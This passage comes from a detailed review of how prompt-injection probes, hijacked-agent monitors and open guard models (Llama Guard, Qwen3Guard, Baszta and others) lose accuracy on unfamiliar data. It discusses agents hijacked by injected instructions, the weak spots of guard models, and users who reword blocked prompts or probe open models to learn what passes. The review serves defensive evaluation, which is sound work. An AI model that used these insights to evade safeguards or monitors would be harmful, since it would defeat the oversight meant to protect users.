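The probe's AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test splits, but only 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. The share of pairs of one attack and one benign prompt that it ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% in cross-validation to 8.8% in LODO testing. Its AUROC's margin above 0.5, the value for random guessing, fell by 17%, about the same as the median loss for cardiovascular models tested in distantly related populations.

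The other language models showed a similar or larger gap:

| Language model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC under LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The rounded AUROCs imply a gap of 16.9 points in the last row, so one of the figures is slightly off. Cross-validation scores barely predicted which classifiers would do better on new data. The smallest Qwen model scored marginally better than Llama in cross-validation but much worse under LODO.

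For the six datasets with official test splits, Fomin also compared the Llama probe's accuracy, the share of samples it classified correctly:

| Dataset | Accuracy on official test split | Accuracy under LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
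| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. The gap for deepset is especially uncertain because its test split has only 116 samples, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points.

The kind of content in a dataset does not predict these results well. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet under LODO the probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the instructions in the Dolly dataset, but 17% of the Enron emails. Results on the same dataset also varied with the language model. On InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in tool outputs, the Llama probe caught 99% of the injections and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

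### Recognizing the dataset

Six of the datasets are wholly malicious and five are wholly benign, so for these eleven, identifying a sample's dataset is enough to label it correctly. Based on the published dataset sizes, a classifier that recognized the dataset and always gave its more common label would be right for 90% of all samples. If it scored each sample by the share of malicious samples in its dataset, its AUROC would be 0.97, above the 0.912 that the real probe achieved under LODO, even though it could not distinguish attacks from benign prompts within any dataset.

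The datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a sample came from. It was right 96.6% of the time with a processed version of the activations, and 89.1% of the time with the raw activations that the main probe used. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. Leinonen and colleagues found something similar with heart recordings, where a network choosing among five sources picked the right one 96.9% of the time.

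This shows that the probe could have used the dataset's identity, not that it did. To look for signs that it had, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable concept. Fomin trained a second classifier on these features and checked how much of its weight each feature kept when one dataset was missing:

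$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of feature *j* in the classifier trained on all the datasets, and *w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup>* is its weight when dataset *i* is left out. Suppose a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the data, drops to 0.3 when one particular dataset is left out, and stays near 2.0 when any other is. Its retention is 0.3/2.0, or 0.15.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts by this rule. The share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Eight of the 14 were not much more common in malicious samples than in benign ones, so they probably served mainly to identify a dataset. The other six were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious samples and would have looked like real signs of an attack if Fomin had not left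 datasets out.

Low retention does not prove that a feature is spurious. Nearly all the password-extraction attempts come from Mosscap, so a feature that responds to requests for a password might lose most of its weight without that dataset, even though it detects a real attack. Mosscap accounted for six of the shortcut features, more than any other dataset.

Removing all 14 shortcuts also barely changed the average AUROC on the datasets with both classes, which went from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The X-ray researchers had stronger evidence because they deliberately changed the pneumonia rates and observed the effect on the networks.

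### Seven attempted repairs

Machine learning researchers have several standard methods for making a classifier depend less on the source of its data. Fomin tried seven, six with Llama and one with Gemma:

| Repair | Change in LODO accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalize the classifier for learning features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
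| Give samples from small datasets more weight (strong version) | −1.0 |
| Give samples from small datasets more weight (mild version) | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign samples | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Switch off the shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of the repairs brought performance close to its cross-validation level. The first repair greatly improved performance on some datasets and greatly reduced it on others, and its results changed when Fomin repeated the training.

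The most informative failure was deleting the directions that identify a dataset, which lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss came from what the chosen directions contained. Deleting them raised accuracy by 21 points on a dataset of injections in emails and lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Fomin concludes that the information that identifies a dataset partly overlaps with the information that identifies an attack. This is plausible, because hidden instructions are part of what distinguishes a collection of emails that contain them from other collections. Researchers who try to remove information about the hospital from medical images face the same problem.

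All seven repairs work with the data already available. Adding datasets from new sources might help more.

### Ranking errors and threshold shifts

The LODO figure of 0.912 comes from pooling the scores of 17 different classifiers, which may not use the same scale. For example, one classifier might give a malicious sample 0.3 and a benign one 0.1, while another, tested on a different dataset, gives its malicious sample 0.9 and its benign one 0.5. Each classifier ranks its own samples perfectly. In the pool, the malicious sample with 0.3 ranks below the benign one with 0.5, so one of the four malicious-benign pairs is in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0.75. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns that pooling can bias the AUROC downward in this way.

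The usual solution is to calculate an AUROC for each dataset and average them. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) recommends the equivalent for hospitals, because a doctor choosing whom to treat compares patients within one hospital. But AUROC can't be calculated for a dataset with only malicious or only benign samples, so only six of Fomin's 17 datasets can be included in the average.

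The score scales did shift between datasets, and the threshold that gave the best F1 was 0.01 for some and 0.73 for another. But there were also ranking errors within datasets. Across the six mixed datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.994 for SafeGuard down to 0.655 for BIPIA, a collection of injections in emails, code and tables. The classifier built on sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.867 within these datasets, compared with 0.838 when the scores from all 17 were pooled. The two figures come from slightly different settings, but they suggest that pooling explains only a small part of the gap.

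The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. They all use a threshold of 0.5, which could be badly wrong for a new dataset. But on jayavibhav, where accuracy fell by 25 points, the best threshold would have raised F1 by less than a point, so most of that drop must come from poor ranking. The threshold mattered more on BIPIA and deepset, where the best one would have raised F1 by 17 and 8 points, respectively.

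Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, separated the two kinds of error more directly. They tested several jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals, including a linear probe, on four language models. They set each threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions. The probe's training data included other samples from Dolly. At the same thresholds, the probe wrongly flagged 12% to 20% of the harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users.

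They then reset the thresholds using other ToxicChat prompts. This brought false alarms back to about 5% or below, but the probe caught fewer attacks. With Llama-2, for example, its average detection rate across twelve families of attack fell from 95% to 71%. With Llama-3, the probe's AUROC for one of these families was 0.59, so no threshold would have worked well. Another detector had an AUROC of 0.92 for the same attacks but caught only 0.2% of them, because nearly all of their scores were below the threshold needed to limit false alarms. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.912 under LODO could likewise be very poor at detecting some attacks.

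### Datasets with both classes

The gap remains even when each dataset contains both classes, so one-sided datasets are not the whole problem. Fomin repeated the comparison with only the six mixed datasets and found a gap of 41.1 points. Most of this was due to BIPIA, which is 95% malicious and therefore almost one-sided. Without BIPIA, the gap was 12.5 points, and it ranged from 3.4 to 22.2 points for single datasets. These seem to be points of accuracy, so they are not comparable with the 8.4 points of AUROC. Islam and colleagues also found a gap using three corpora that each contained both classes.

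A mixed dataset can still contain shortcuts, for instance if its creators wrote the attacks themselves but copied the harmless prompts from elsewhere. Disagreement about labels may also explain some of the gap. The Qualifire dataset's malicious samples include role-playing prompts, and deepset's include attempts to elicit political bias, which other teams might label harmless. Leaving out datasets cannot distinguish such disagreement from a failure to recognize attacks. That would require relabeling samples from every dataset under one policy.

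### Is LODO too harsh?

In some ways, LODO is harder than deployment. When Mosscap is the test set, the classifier has no dedicated training data on password extraction. A developer would train the final classifier on all the datasets and could add labelled examples from the product it will protect. Leinonen and colleagues note that leaving out one source can make results too pessimistic when there are only two or three sources, because each provides much of the variety in the training data. With 17 datasets this is less of a problem, except for attacks that only one of them covers.

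LODO is too easy in other ways. Datasets can resemble each other because their creators used similar methods or copied the same texts. Fomin found that 10.5% of the samples had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them benign. A prompt that appears in two datasets is still in the training data when one of them is left out, although Fomin describes this as a leak that LODO eliminates. The false alarm rates under LODO may therefore be somewhat too low.

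Fomin also tried leaving out whole categories, such as harmful requests or injections. Overall accuracy fell by another 2.6 points. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%, because AdvBench and HarmBench are similar and training on one had helped with the other. A new kind of attack would be more like a missing category than a missing dataset. Attackers who adapt to the classifier would make its task harder still, and LODO does not test for that.

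The choice of datasets probably matters more than the method. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds transferred better between two collections of real users' prompts than from curated prompts to either one. A LODO test on traffic from several real products might therefore show a smaller gap than one on curated datasets, and it would be closer to what hospitals do. The 0.912 is a poor forecast for any one product. The range of 0.655 to 0.994 within the mixed datasets better shows how uncertain performance on the next product is.

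### Detectors for hijacked agents

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as email or a payment service. If a prompt injection succeeds, the agent works for the attacker, and a detector may be able to detect this from the record of the agent's tool calls. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. Six did not test on a second benchmark or source, and the other five did so only partially.

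The researchers ran this test themselves with two benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic records from one generator. From AgentDojo, they took records of real runs by five language models, 2,294 of them hijacked and 392 benign. They trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on both benchmarks. They also trained the same kinds of detector on part of AgentDojo and tested them on other tasks there, to find out whether the detectors could learn to recognize its hijacked runs at all. These are the AUROCs:

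| What the detector uses | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as the number of calls | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool names | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Behaviour and the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| A numerical summary of each step's meaning | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
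| The words in the record | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, even though the last column shows that AgentDojo can be learned. The word-based detector was nearly perfect on whichever benchmark it was trained on and useless on the other. On AgentDrift, one of its strongest clues was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of the benign training records and 5% of the hijacked ones. On AgentDojo, a rule that looked for five fixed phrases had an AUROC of 0.998.

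These losses of 26 to 48 points are much larger than Fomin's. Abbasi and colleagues point out that their two benchmarks differ in several ways at once, including the tools, the tasks, the attacks and the definition of a hijacked run. They also trained their detectors on a single source, while Fomin used 16, which may have helped Fomin's detectors.

Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift, so the researchers isolated the effect of unfamiliar tools by returning to AgentDrift and hiding a growing share of the tool names during testing. With every name visible, the detector that used the order of calls had an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.830 for the detector that used only general behaviour. With every name hidden, the call-order detector's AUROC fell to 0.674 and its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%, while the behaviour-only detector's AUROC stayed at 0.830. A third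 detector, which used behaviour and tool names, lost its advantage over the behaviour-only detector when about half the tool calls were unfamiliar. A developer who picked the detector that performed best on familiar tools could therefore end up with the worst one for a new customer with different tools.

The detector did worse on unfamiliar tools because it represented them all by the same "unknown" input, which never occurred in its training data. The researchers retrained it with 20% of the tool names replaced by "unknown". Its AUROC on familiar tools was 0.943, no worse than before, and its AUROC with every name hidden rose from 0.674 to 0.794. The false alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%. This repair worked better than Fomin's seven repairs, probably because the researchers knew which input caused the problem.

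One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did work on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark. It uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Its AUROC was 0.930 with an open Llama model and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It receives the agent's actions but not the text that tools return, so it cannot rely on the fixed phrases in the attacks. However, AgentDojo was not entirely new to the monitor, because Meta had evaluated its instructions on that benchmark and may have refined them with it in mind.

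## Open guard models on other people's test sets

Fomin and AgentDrift trained their own classifiers for their experiments. Open guard models are already trained and anyone can download them, so outsiders can test them unchanged, as Michigan's researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model.

### Llama Guard and OpenAI's policy

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan and colleagues tested it on the quarter of Meta's corpus that they had held back, on 1,680 prompts labelled by OpenAI, and on ToxicChat. They also ran two older moderation tools, one from OpenAI and one from Google (Perspective API), on the same prompts. They reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity:

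| Classifier | Meta's test set | OpenAI's dataset | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

AUPRC, like F1, depends on prevalence, so Llama Guard's drop from 0.945 on Meta's test set to 0.626 on ToxicChat may partly reflect the different shares of unsafe prompts. Random ranking would score about 0.48 on Meta's test set, where 48% of prompts are unsafe, and much less on ToxicChat, where most prompts are harmless. All three classifiers did worst on ToxicChat. Llama Guard leads OpenAI's tool by 0.18 on Meta's data and by 0.04 on ToxicChat, and trails it by 0.01 on OpenAI's data.

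Llama Guard reads the harm policy as part of its input, so a user can change the policy without retraining the model. On OpenAI's dataset, it scored 0.837 with Meta's own policy and 0.847, the figure in the table, with OpenAI's categories. Adding two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872, above the score of OpenAI's tool. The weights stayed the same, but the last result is closer to a hospital tuning a model on local cases than to a strict external validation.

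Inan and colleagues also trained Llama Guard and Llama 2, the general model it was built from, further on ToxicChat. Llama Guard did about as well with 20% of the training data as Llama 2 did with all of it. A company with its own policy may therefore need far fewer labelled examples if it starts from another developer's guard model rather than a general model.

### How later developers report their tests

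Qwen tested Qwen3Guard on seven English prompt benchmarks and reports an average F1 of 90.0 for the largest version. The best competitor, PolyGuard, averaged 87.0. But the 90.0 takes the better score from Qwen3Guard's two modes, strict and loose, on each benchmark. On OpenAI's dataset, for example, the loose mode scored 81.3 and the strict mode 68.8. Either mode alone averages about 86 over the seven benchmarks, slightly below PolyGuard.

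Qwen's choice makes some sense because the benchmarks follow different policies, and a company would pick the mode that suits its own policy. But the company would have to pick before seeing the results, and the competitors had only one mode.

In *Granite Guardian*, IBM's Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) report an AUROC of 0.871 on benchmarks of harmful content and call their model the most generalizable one available. AUROC does not measure how many harmful prompts the model catches at its default setting, and it cannot be compared with Meta's AUPRC or Qwen's F1.

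Datasets from different teams can also share a source. IBM's team began with 7,000 pairs of prompts and responses, and took the prompts from conversations that Anthropic had published. Llama Guard's prompts also came from conversations Anthropic had published, so a test of either team's model on the other's data would not be fully external.

### Developers usually win on their own test sets

Meta's lead on its own data is typical. The table below compares guard models on test sets from their own developers with the best other model in the same comparison. The figures are F1 scores from Qwen's report and from Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*:

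| Test set | Model from the same developers | F1 | Best other model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, prompts | WildGuard | 88.7 | ExpGuard | 86.1 |
| BeaverTails, responses | BeaverDam | 89.9 | MD-Judge | 86.7 |
| HarmBench, responses | HarmBench-Mistral | 86.8 | WildGuard | 86.3 |
| Aegis2.0, prompts | NemoGuard | 86.8 | PolyGuard | 86.3 |
| OpenAI's dataset, prompts | OpenAI's moderation tool | 79.0 | Azure AI Content Safety | 80.6 |
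| ExpGuard, prompts | ExpGuard | 93.3 | WildGuard | 84.4 |
| Qwen's political prompts, in Chinese | Qwen3Guard | 88.6 | PolyGuard | 48.3 |

The model built by the test set's own developers won in six of the seven rows. A competitor ran the comparison in the first four, so developers favoring their own models cannot explain those results. A model that does well on its developers' data can do poorly elsewhere. For example, BeaverDam beat WildGuard by 6 points on BeaverTails but lost to it by 28 points on HarmBench responses.

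Qwen3Guard's two largest leads are on test sets about subjects the other models may not have been built for. Qwen's political prompts concern false information about governments and public figures, a category in Qwen's harm policy. On two other Chinese test sets, translated from ToxicChat and WildGuard, Qwen3Guard led the best competitor by only 9 points and 1 point.

ExpGuard covers finance, medicine and law, where a harmful request may contain no alarming words. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so someone who asks how to hide large haircuts may be planning to mislead investors. Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts about them. Three language models then labelled the prompts. The test set has 2,275 items.

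The ExpGuard model scored 93.3 on these prompts and WildGuard scored 84.4. When Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard without the specialist examples, it scored 85.3, so nearly all of its lead came from those examples, which were made in the same way as the test set. Removing them barely changed its average on six public prompt benchmarks, which fell from 85.7 to 85.1.

This result shows that specialist training data helps with specialist prompts of the same style. It is weaker evidence about the prompts that bankers, doctors and lawyers type. People with banking experience checked the finance labels, but they were co-authors of the paper, and no outside experts checked the medical or legal labels. Some labels are debatable. For example, one prompt labelled harmful asks about betting with several bookmakers to lock in a profit, a practice the paper says is not always illegal.

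### A benchmark of 14 models

Comparisons by outsiders avoid the home advantage but have problems of their own. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 models on 79,331 texts from four public datasets. They ranked the models by sensitivity, which they call recall, on the grounds that missing harmful content is worse than flagging harmless content. The false alarm rates below follow from their published sensitivity and precision:

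| Model | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 84% | 46% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron Safety (8B) | 77% | 31% | 0.76 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 74% | 33% | 0.73 |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 69% | 25% | 0.73 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 33% | 11% | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard (20B) | 25% | 7% | 0.38 |
| Flagging every text | 100% | 100% | 0.71 |

The last row gives the results of flagging every text, and shows how little a high sensitivity means by itself. Because 55% of the texts are labelled unsafe, flagging everything gives a higher F1 than eight of the 14 models. Qwen3Guard had the highest sensitivity of the models but also flagged almost half of the safe texts. If only 1% of texts were unsafe, fewer than 2 in 100 of its flags would be correct.

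Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on Harsh and colleagues' decision to count its "controversial" label as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the model's sensitivity would have been 47% and its false alarm rate about 7%, and it would have ranked tenth, near the bottom.

The labels are a more serious problem. About 85% of the texts, including every safe one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings from web pages. The researchers labelled these texts unsafe if Perspective API gave them a toxicity score above 0.5, so for most of the benchmark the reference standard is another classifier. With a cut-off of 0.3, 91% of all the texts in the benchmark would have been labelled unsafe, and with 0.7 only about 25%. Harsh and colleagues found that the models with the highest sensitivity stayed in the same order when the cut-off changed, but their sensitivity changed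 a lot. Qwen3Guard's was 71% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 92% with 0.7.

The benchmark is more useful for finding weak spots than for choosing the best model. For example, Qwen3Guard caught only 55% of the 154 forbidden requests in StrongREJECT, while the next four models in the ranking caught all 154.

### Prompts the models had not seen

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. These are some of the results, as the share of prompts classified correctly:

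| Model | Public prompts | Unseen prompts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so Qwen3Guard's accuracy on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 42%. Chance cannot explain a gap of 57 points, but it could explain much of the difference between the models that scored best on unseen prompts.

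The gap between Qwen3Guard's results on the public and unseen prompts is just as large without the harmless prompts. Young's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful unseen ones. Including the harmless prompts could have distorted the comparison, because Qwen3Guard was better at passing them than at catching harmful ones, and they made up more than a third of the public set but only 10 of the 145 unseen prompts.

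Young considers the gap between accuracy on public and unseen prompts a better measure than overall accuracy, and singles out Granite Guardian 3.2 for having the smallest gap. But a small gap is a poor reason to choose a classifier. Tossing a coin would give 50% accuracy on both sets and therefore no gap, and Granite Guardian 3.2 was only slightly more accurate than that on the public prompts. Flagging every unseen prompt would have been right 93% of the time.

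Young also deliberately made the unseen prompts harder by making them less explicit than the public ones, most of which state a harmful aim openly. Young acknowledges that this may have favoured styles expected to fool the models. The public prompts themselves varied greatly in difficulty. Across all models, the error rate was between 9% and 28% for the categories of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and 57% for a collection of real-world jailbreaks.

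The unseen prompts may not all have been harmful. One of Young's examples is a question many companies would want their chatbot to answer, about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information).

Some errors may also come from how an outsider runs a model. Young tried seven instruction templates on five of the models. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% depending on the template, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point. Two other models sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of classifying it.

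Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have seen some of the public prompts in training but says the study cannot prove it. A drop in performance on new data can have at least four causes, each needing a different fix: test items in the training data, a different harm policy, harder or different content, and a threshold that does not suit the new data.

### Test items in the training data

If a model was trained on a test item, its answer may come from memory. Developers can check for this by searching their training data for the test items, but few outsiders can.

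Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, did so for a Polish safety classifier they had built at the company Billennium. They ignored capital letters and extra spaces and looked for exact matches with six public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | Found in the training data | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL-Guard | 900 | 899 | 0.997 |
| PL-Guard, altered to be harder | 900 | 765 | not listed |
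| KLEJ CBD (cyberbullying) | 1,000 | 149 | 0.67 |
| BAN-PL (moderated social media posts) | 24,000 | 461 | 0.67 |
| HateCheck-PL | 3,815 | 0 | 0.64 |
| PolyGuard-PL | 1,725 | 0 | 0.56 |

The team had added PL-Guard's test data to the training pool as an ordinary source, and noticed only when they ran this check. They discarded the PL-Guard result. For KLEJ CBD and BAN-PL, they removed the matching items before calculating F1.

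Memorization may not explain the whole difference between 0.997 and the other scores, because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and labels. To isolate the effect of memorization, the team would have to retrain the classifier without PL-Guard and test it on PL-Guard again. An exact search also misses paraphrased or translated texts. Górski and colleagues could audit only their own model, so they could not rule out that the competitors they tested had been trained on some of the same benchmarks.

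A sharp drop in performance on new data does not prove memorization. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a widely used classifier from the company Protect AI had a perfect F1 on a test set that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 prompts published after the classifier's release. The paper attributes this drop to memorization. But Protect AI built the classifier to detect prompt injections, and the new test set consists of harmful requests and harmless counterparts. The classifier may have scored zero because it correctly found no injections in them.

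### Two policies, two labels

In IBM's policy, one example of a harmful prompt is a user complaining about an idiotic neighbour and asking for swearwords to insult him. IBM counts it as profanity. Meta's 2023 policy has categories for violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning, and the request fits none of them. Meta's hate category covers hostility based on characteristics such as race or religion. A classifier that labels the prompt safe is therefore right under Meta's policy and wrong under IBM's.

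Meta's policy is sometimes stricter than Qwen's. For example, Meta requires replies to users who mention self-harm to link to health resources, while Qwen's policy treats self-harm content as unsafe only if it promotes, encourages or explains self-harm.

A benchmark can make such differences look like failures. In the comparison of 14 models, Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of violent texts but only 12% of profane ones. Harsh and colleagues describe models with low sensitivity as dangerously conservative. A simpler explanation for the profanity result is that Meta never intended Llama Guard to block swearing.

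The Polish classifier Baszta made the opposite error. It wrongly flagged 5.5% of safe texts in its developers' own validation data, but 85.5% of the "neutral" posts in BAN-PL, which a social media site's moderators had left up. Many of these posts are full of insults and profanity, and Baszta's developers had trained it to detect such language rather than to predict what moderators would remove. Another Polish classifier, Bielik Guard, flagged only 23% of the neutral posts and had a higher F1.

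The Qwen team found that benchmarks disagree more about prompts than about responses. The team suspects that some benchmark makers would let borderline prompts through because the chatbot may answer them safely, while others would block them before they reach the chatbot. Both designs are reasonable, but a guard model built for one will do badly on a test built for the other.

One remedy is to relabel the datasets under a single policy. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes GuardZoo, which combines 32,460 samples from nine datasets, including Aegis2.0, WildGuardMix, ToxicChat and BeaverTails. Several language models relabelled the samples under a policy with 15 categories, and people settled the disputed cases. This removes conflicts between the datasets, but a company whose policy differs from GuardZoo's would still have to label its own test set.

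### Harder or different content

New prompts can be harder to judge even when the training and test sets follow the same policy and do not overlap. For example, recognizing the harm in ExpGuard's finance questions takes knowledge that ordinary safety datasets do not cover. The experiment that left specialist examples out of training suggests that adding relevant training data helps, at least when the test prompts resemble it.

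Young's study cannot separate difficulty from memorization because the unseen prompts were both new and less explicit. A better design would add new prompts that are as explicit as the public ones. If a model did well on these but badly on the less explicit ones, difficulty would be the likely cause. If it did badly on both, memorization or overfitting to the public datasets would be more likely. The hip-fracture researchers used the same logic when they matched patients on everything but the fracture.

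### A copied threshold

Guard models, like sepsis models, can perform poorly with a threshold that came from other data. At its default threshold of 0.5, Bielik Guard had an F1 of 0.088 on the Polish cyberbullying benchmark. Górski and colleagues chose a new threshold using a separate validation set, which raised the same model's F1 to 0.438. Testing only at the default threshold would have badly underestimated the model.

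Comparisons between guard models are misleading when only one model's thresholds have been tuned. Górski and colleagues first tuned Baszta's thresholds but left Bielik Guard's at the default, and Baszta had the higher average F1 over five categories (0.699 against 0.619). When they tuned both on the same data, Bielik Guard scored higher (0.782 against 0.712), although the test set was too small to establish which model was better.

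Tuning thresholds on the wrong data can be worse than not tuning them. The 520 prompts in that comparison are all harmful, and 505 of them count as crime. The thresholds that gave Baszta its best F1 on these prompts also made it flag every safe text as crime. With thresholds fitted to a mix of safe and harmful texts, its false alarm rate fell to 5.5%, but its average F1 on the harmful prompts fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

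A new threshold also cannot undo the effect of prevalence on PPV. HerBERT-PL-Guard, another Polish classifier, had the best F1 on PolyGuard-PL (0.816), where 44% of the prompts are harmful. Bielik Guard's developers had earlier tested both classifiers on real user traffic, where probably only a few percent of prompts were harmful. Only 32% of HerBERT-PL-Guard's flags were correct, compared with 78% of Bielik Guard's. This is also another case of a classifier doing better on its own developers' data.

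### Users who adapt

All four causes can affect a hospital model in some form. Safety classifiers have a further problem, because a user whose prompt is blocked can reword it and try again. Qwen warns that its model may do worse against such users than on standard benchmarks. *UniGuard* (2026) adds that people can use a guard model to study which content it flags and which it allows. If the model is openly released, they can do this on their own computers, and the company that relies on it will not notice.

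Results on past data can overstate future performance because the people who wrote the test prompts faced a different filter or none, and had no reason to avoid the new one. Tests also usually measure performance per prompt, while a determined user needs only one prompt to get through. If a classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts and a user makes ten attempts, each with an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. Real attempts are not independent. If the user makes only small changes, the classifier may catch them all, but a user who learns from each refusal may need fewer than ten attempts.

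Fixed collections of reworded prompts capture part of this effect. PolyGuard-PL contains 915 plain prompts and 810 that disguise the request, and the share of harmful prompts is similar in both groups. Bielik Guard's F1 was 0.51 on the plain prompts and 0.43 on the disguised ones. Baszta, whose training data included more disguised prompts, dropped only from 0.57 to 0.55. Choi and colleagues made ExpGuard more robust by adding 270 disguised prompts to its training data. But the people who wrote these test prompts were not responding to Baszta or ExpGuard, so the results measure how the models handle known disguises and don't show what users will try next.

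The problem mainly affects sensitivity, and mainly for users who are determined to get a harmful answer. Someone who types a harmful request without thinking about the filter will probably behave much like the people in the test data. Even so, a company that reviews only flagged prompts could misread a fall in the number of flags, because harmful use may have declined or users may have learned to avoid the filter. To tell which, it would also have to label a sample of the prompts that the classifier let through.

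## A self-harm detector moved from social media to chatbot replies

Social media posts are convenient training data for a safety classifier because there are millions of them, already sorted by topic into forums. But a chatbot's replies and much of what its users type read very differently. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes what happened when IBM moved a self-harm detector from social media posts to chatbot replies.

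They trained the detector on posts from two Reddit forums. Every post from SuicideWatch, where people write about suicidal thoughts, counted as self-harm, and every post from a forum for teenagers counted as harmless. The labels came from the forums, not from anyone reading the posts. As with many of Fomin's datasets, a classifier that identified the forum would get the label right. Of the 40,000 posts, they used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for the home test.

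The second test used 20,000 texts from IBM's internal logs, which contain users' prompts and language models' replies. Five people labelled the texts, and Zhang and Ren kept only those all five agreed on, which probably removed many hard cases.

| | Reddit posts | Chatbot logs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96% | 36% |
| False alarm rate | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| PPV | 98% | 30% |

These percentages imply that 89 of the 20,000 log texts concerned self-harm. The detector caught 32 of them, missed 57, and flagged 74 harmless texts. Seven in ten of its flags were therefore wrong, compared with one in fifty on Reddit. Zhang and Ren call such detectors almost unusable because they block so much harmless text.

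The detector was less likely to flag a harmless text in the logs than on Reddit. Its PPV still fell because self-harm made up about half of the Reddit posts and only 0.4% of the log texts. Had the detector kept its Reddit sensitivity and false alarm rate, it would have caught about 85 cases in the logs and flagged about 350 harmless texts, for a PPV of 20%, which is lower than the 30% it achieved. The real decline was in sensitivity, which rarity alone does not explain.

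### Does machine-written text explain the drop?

Zhang and Ren hypothesized that language models write differently from people, and that people use language models for far more topics than the two forums cover.

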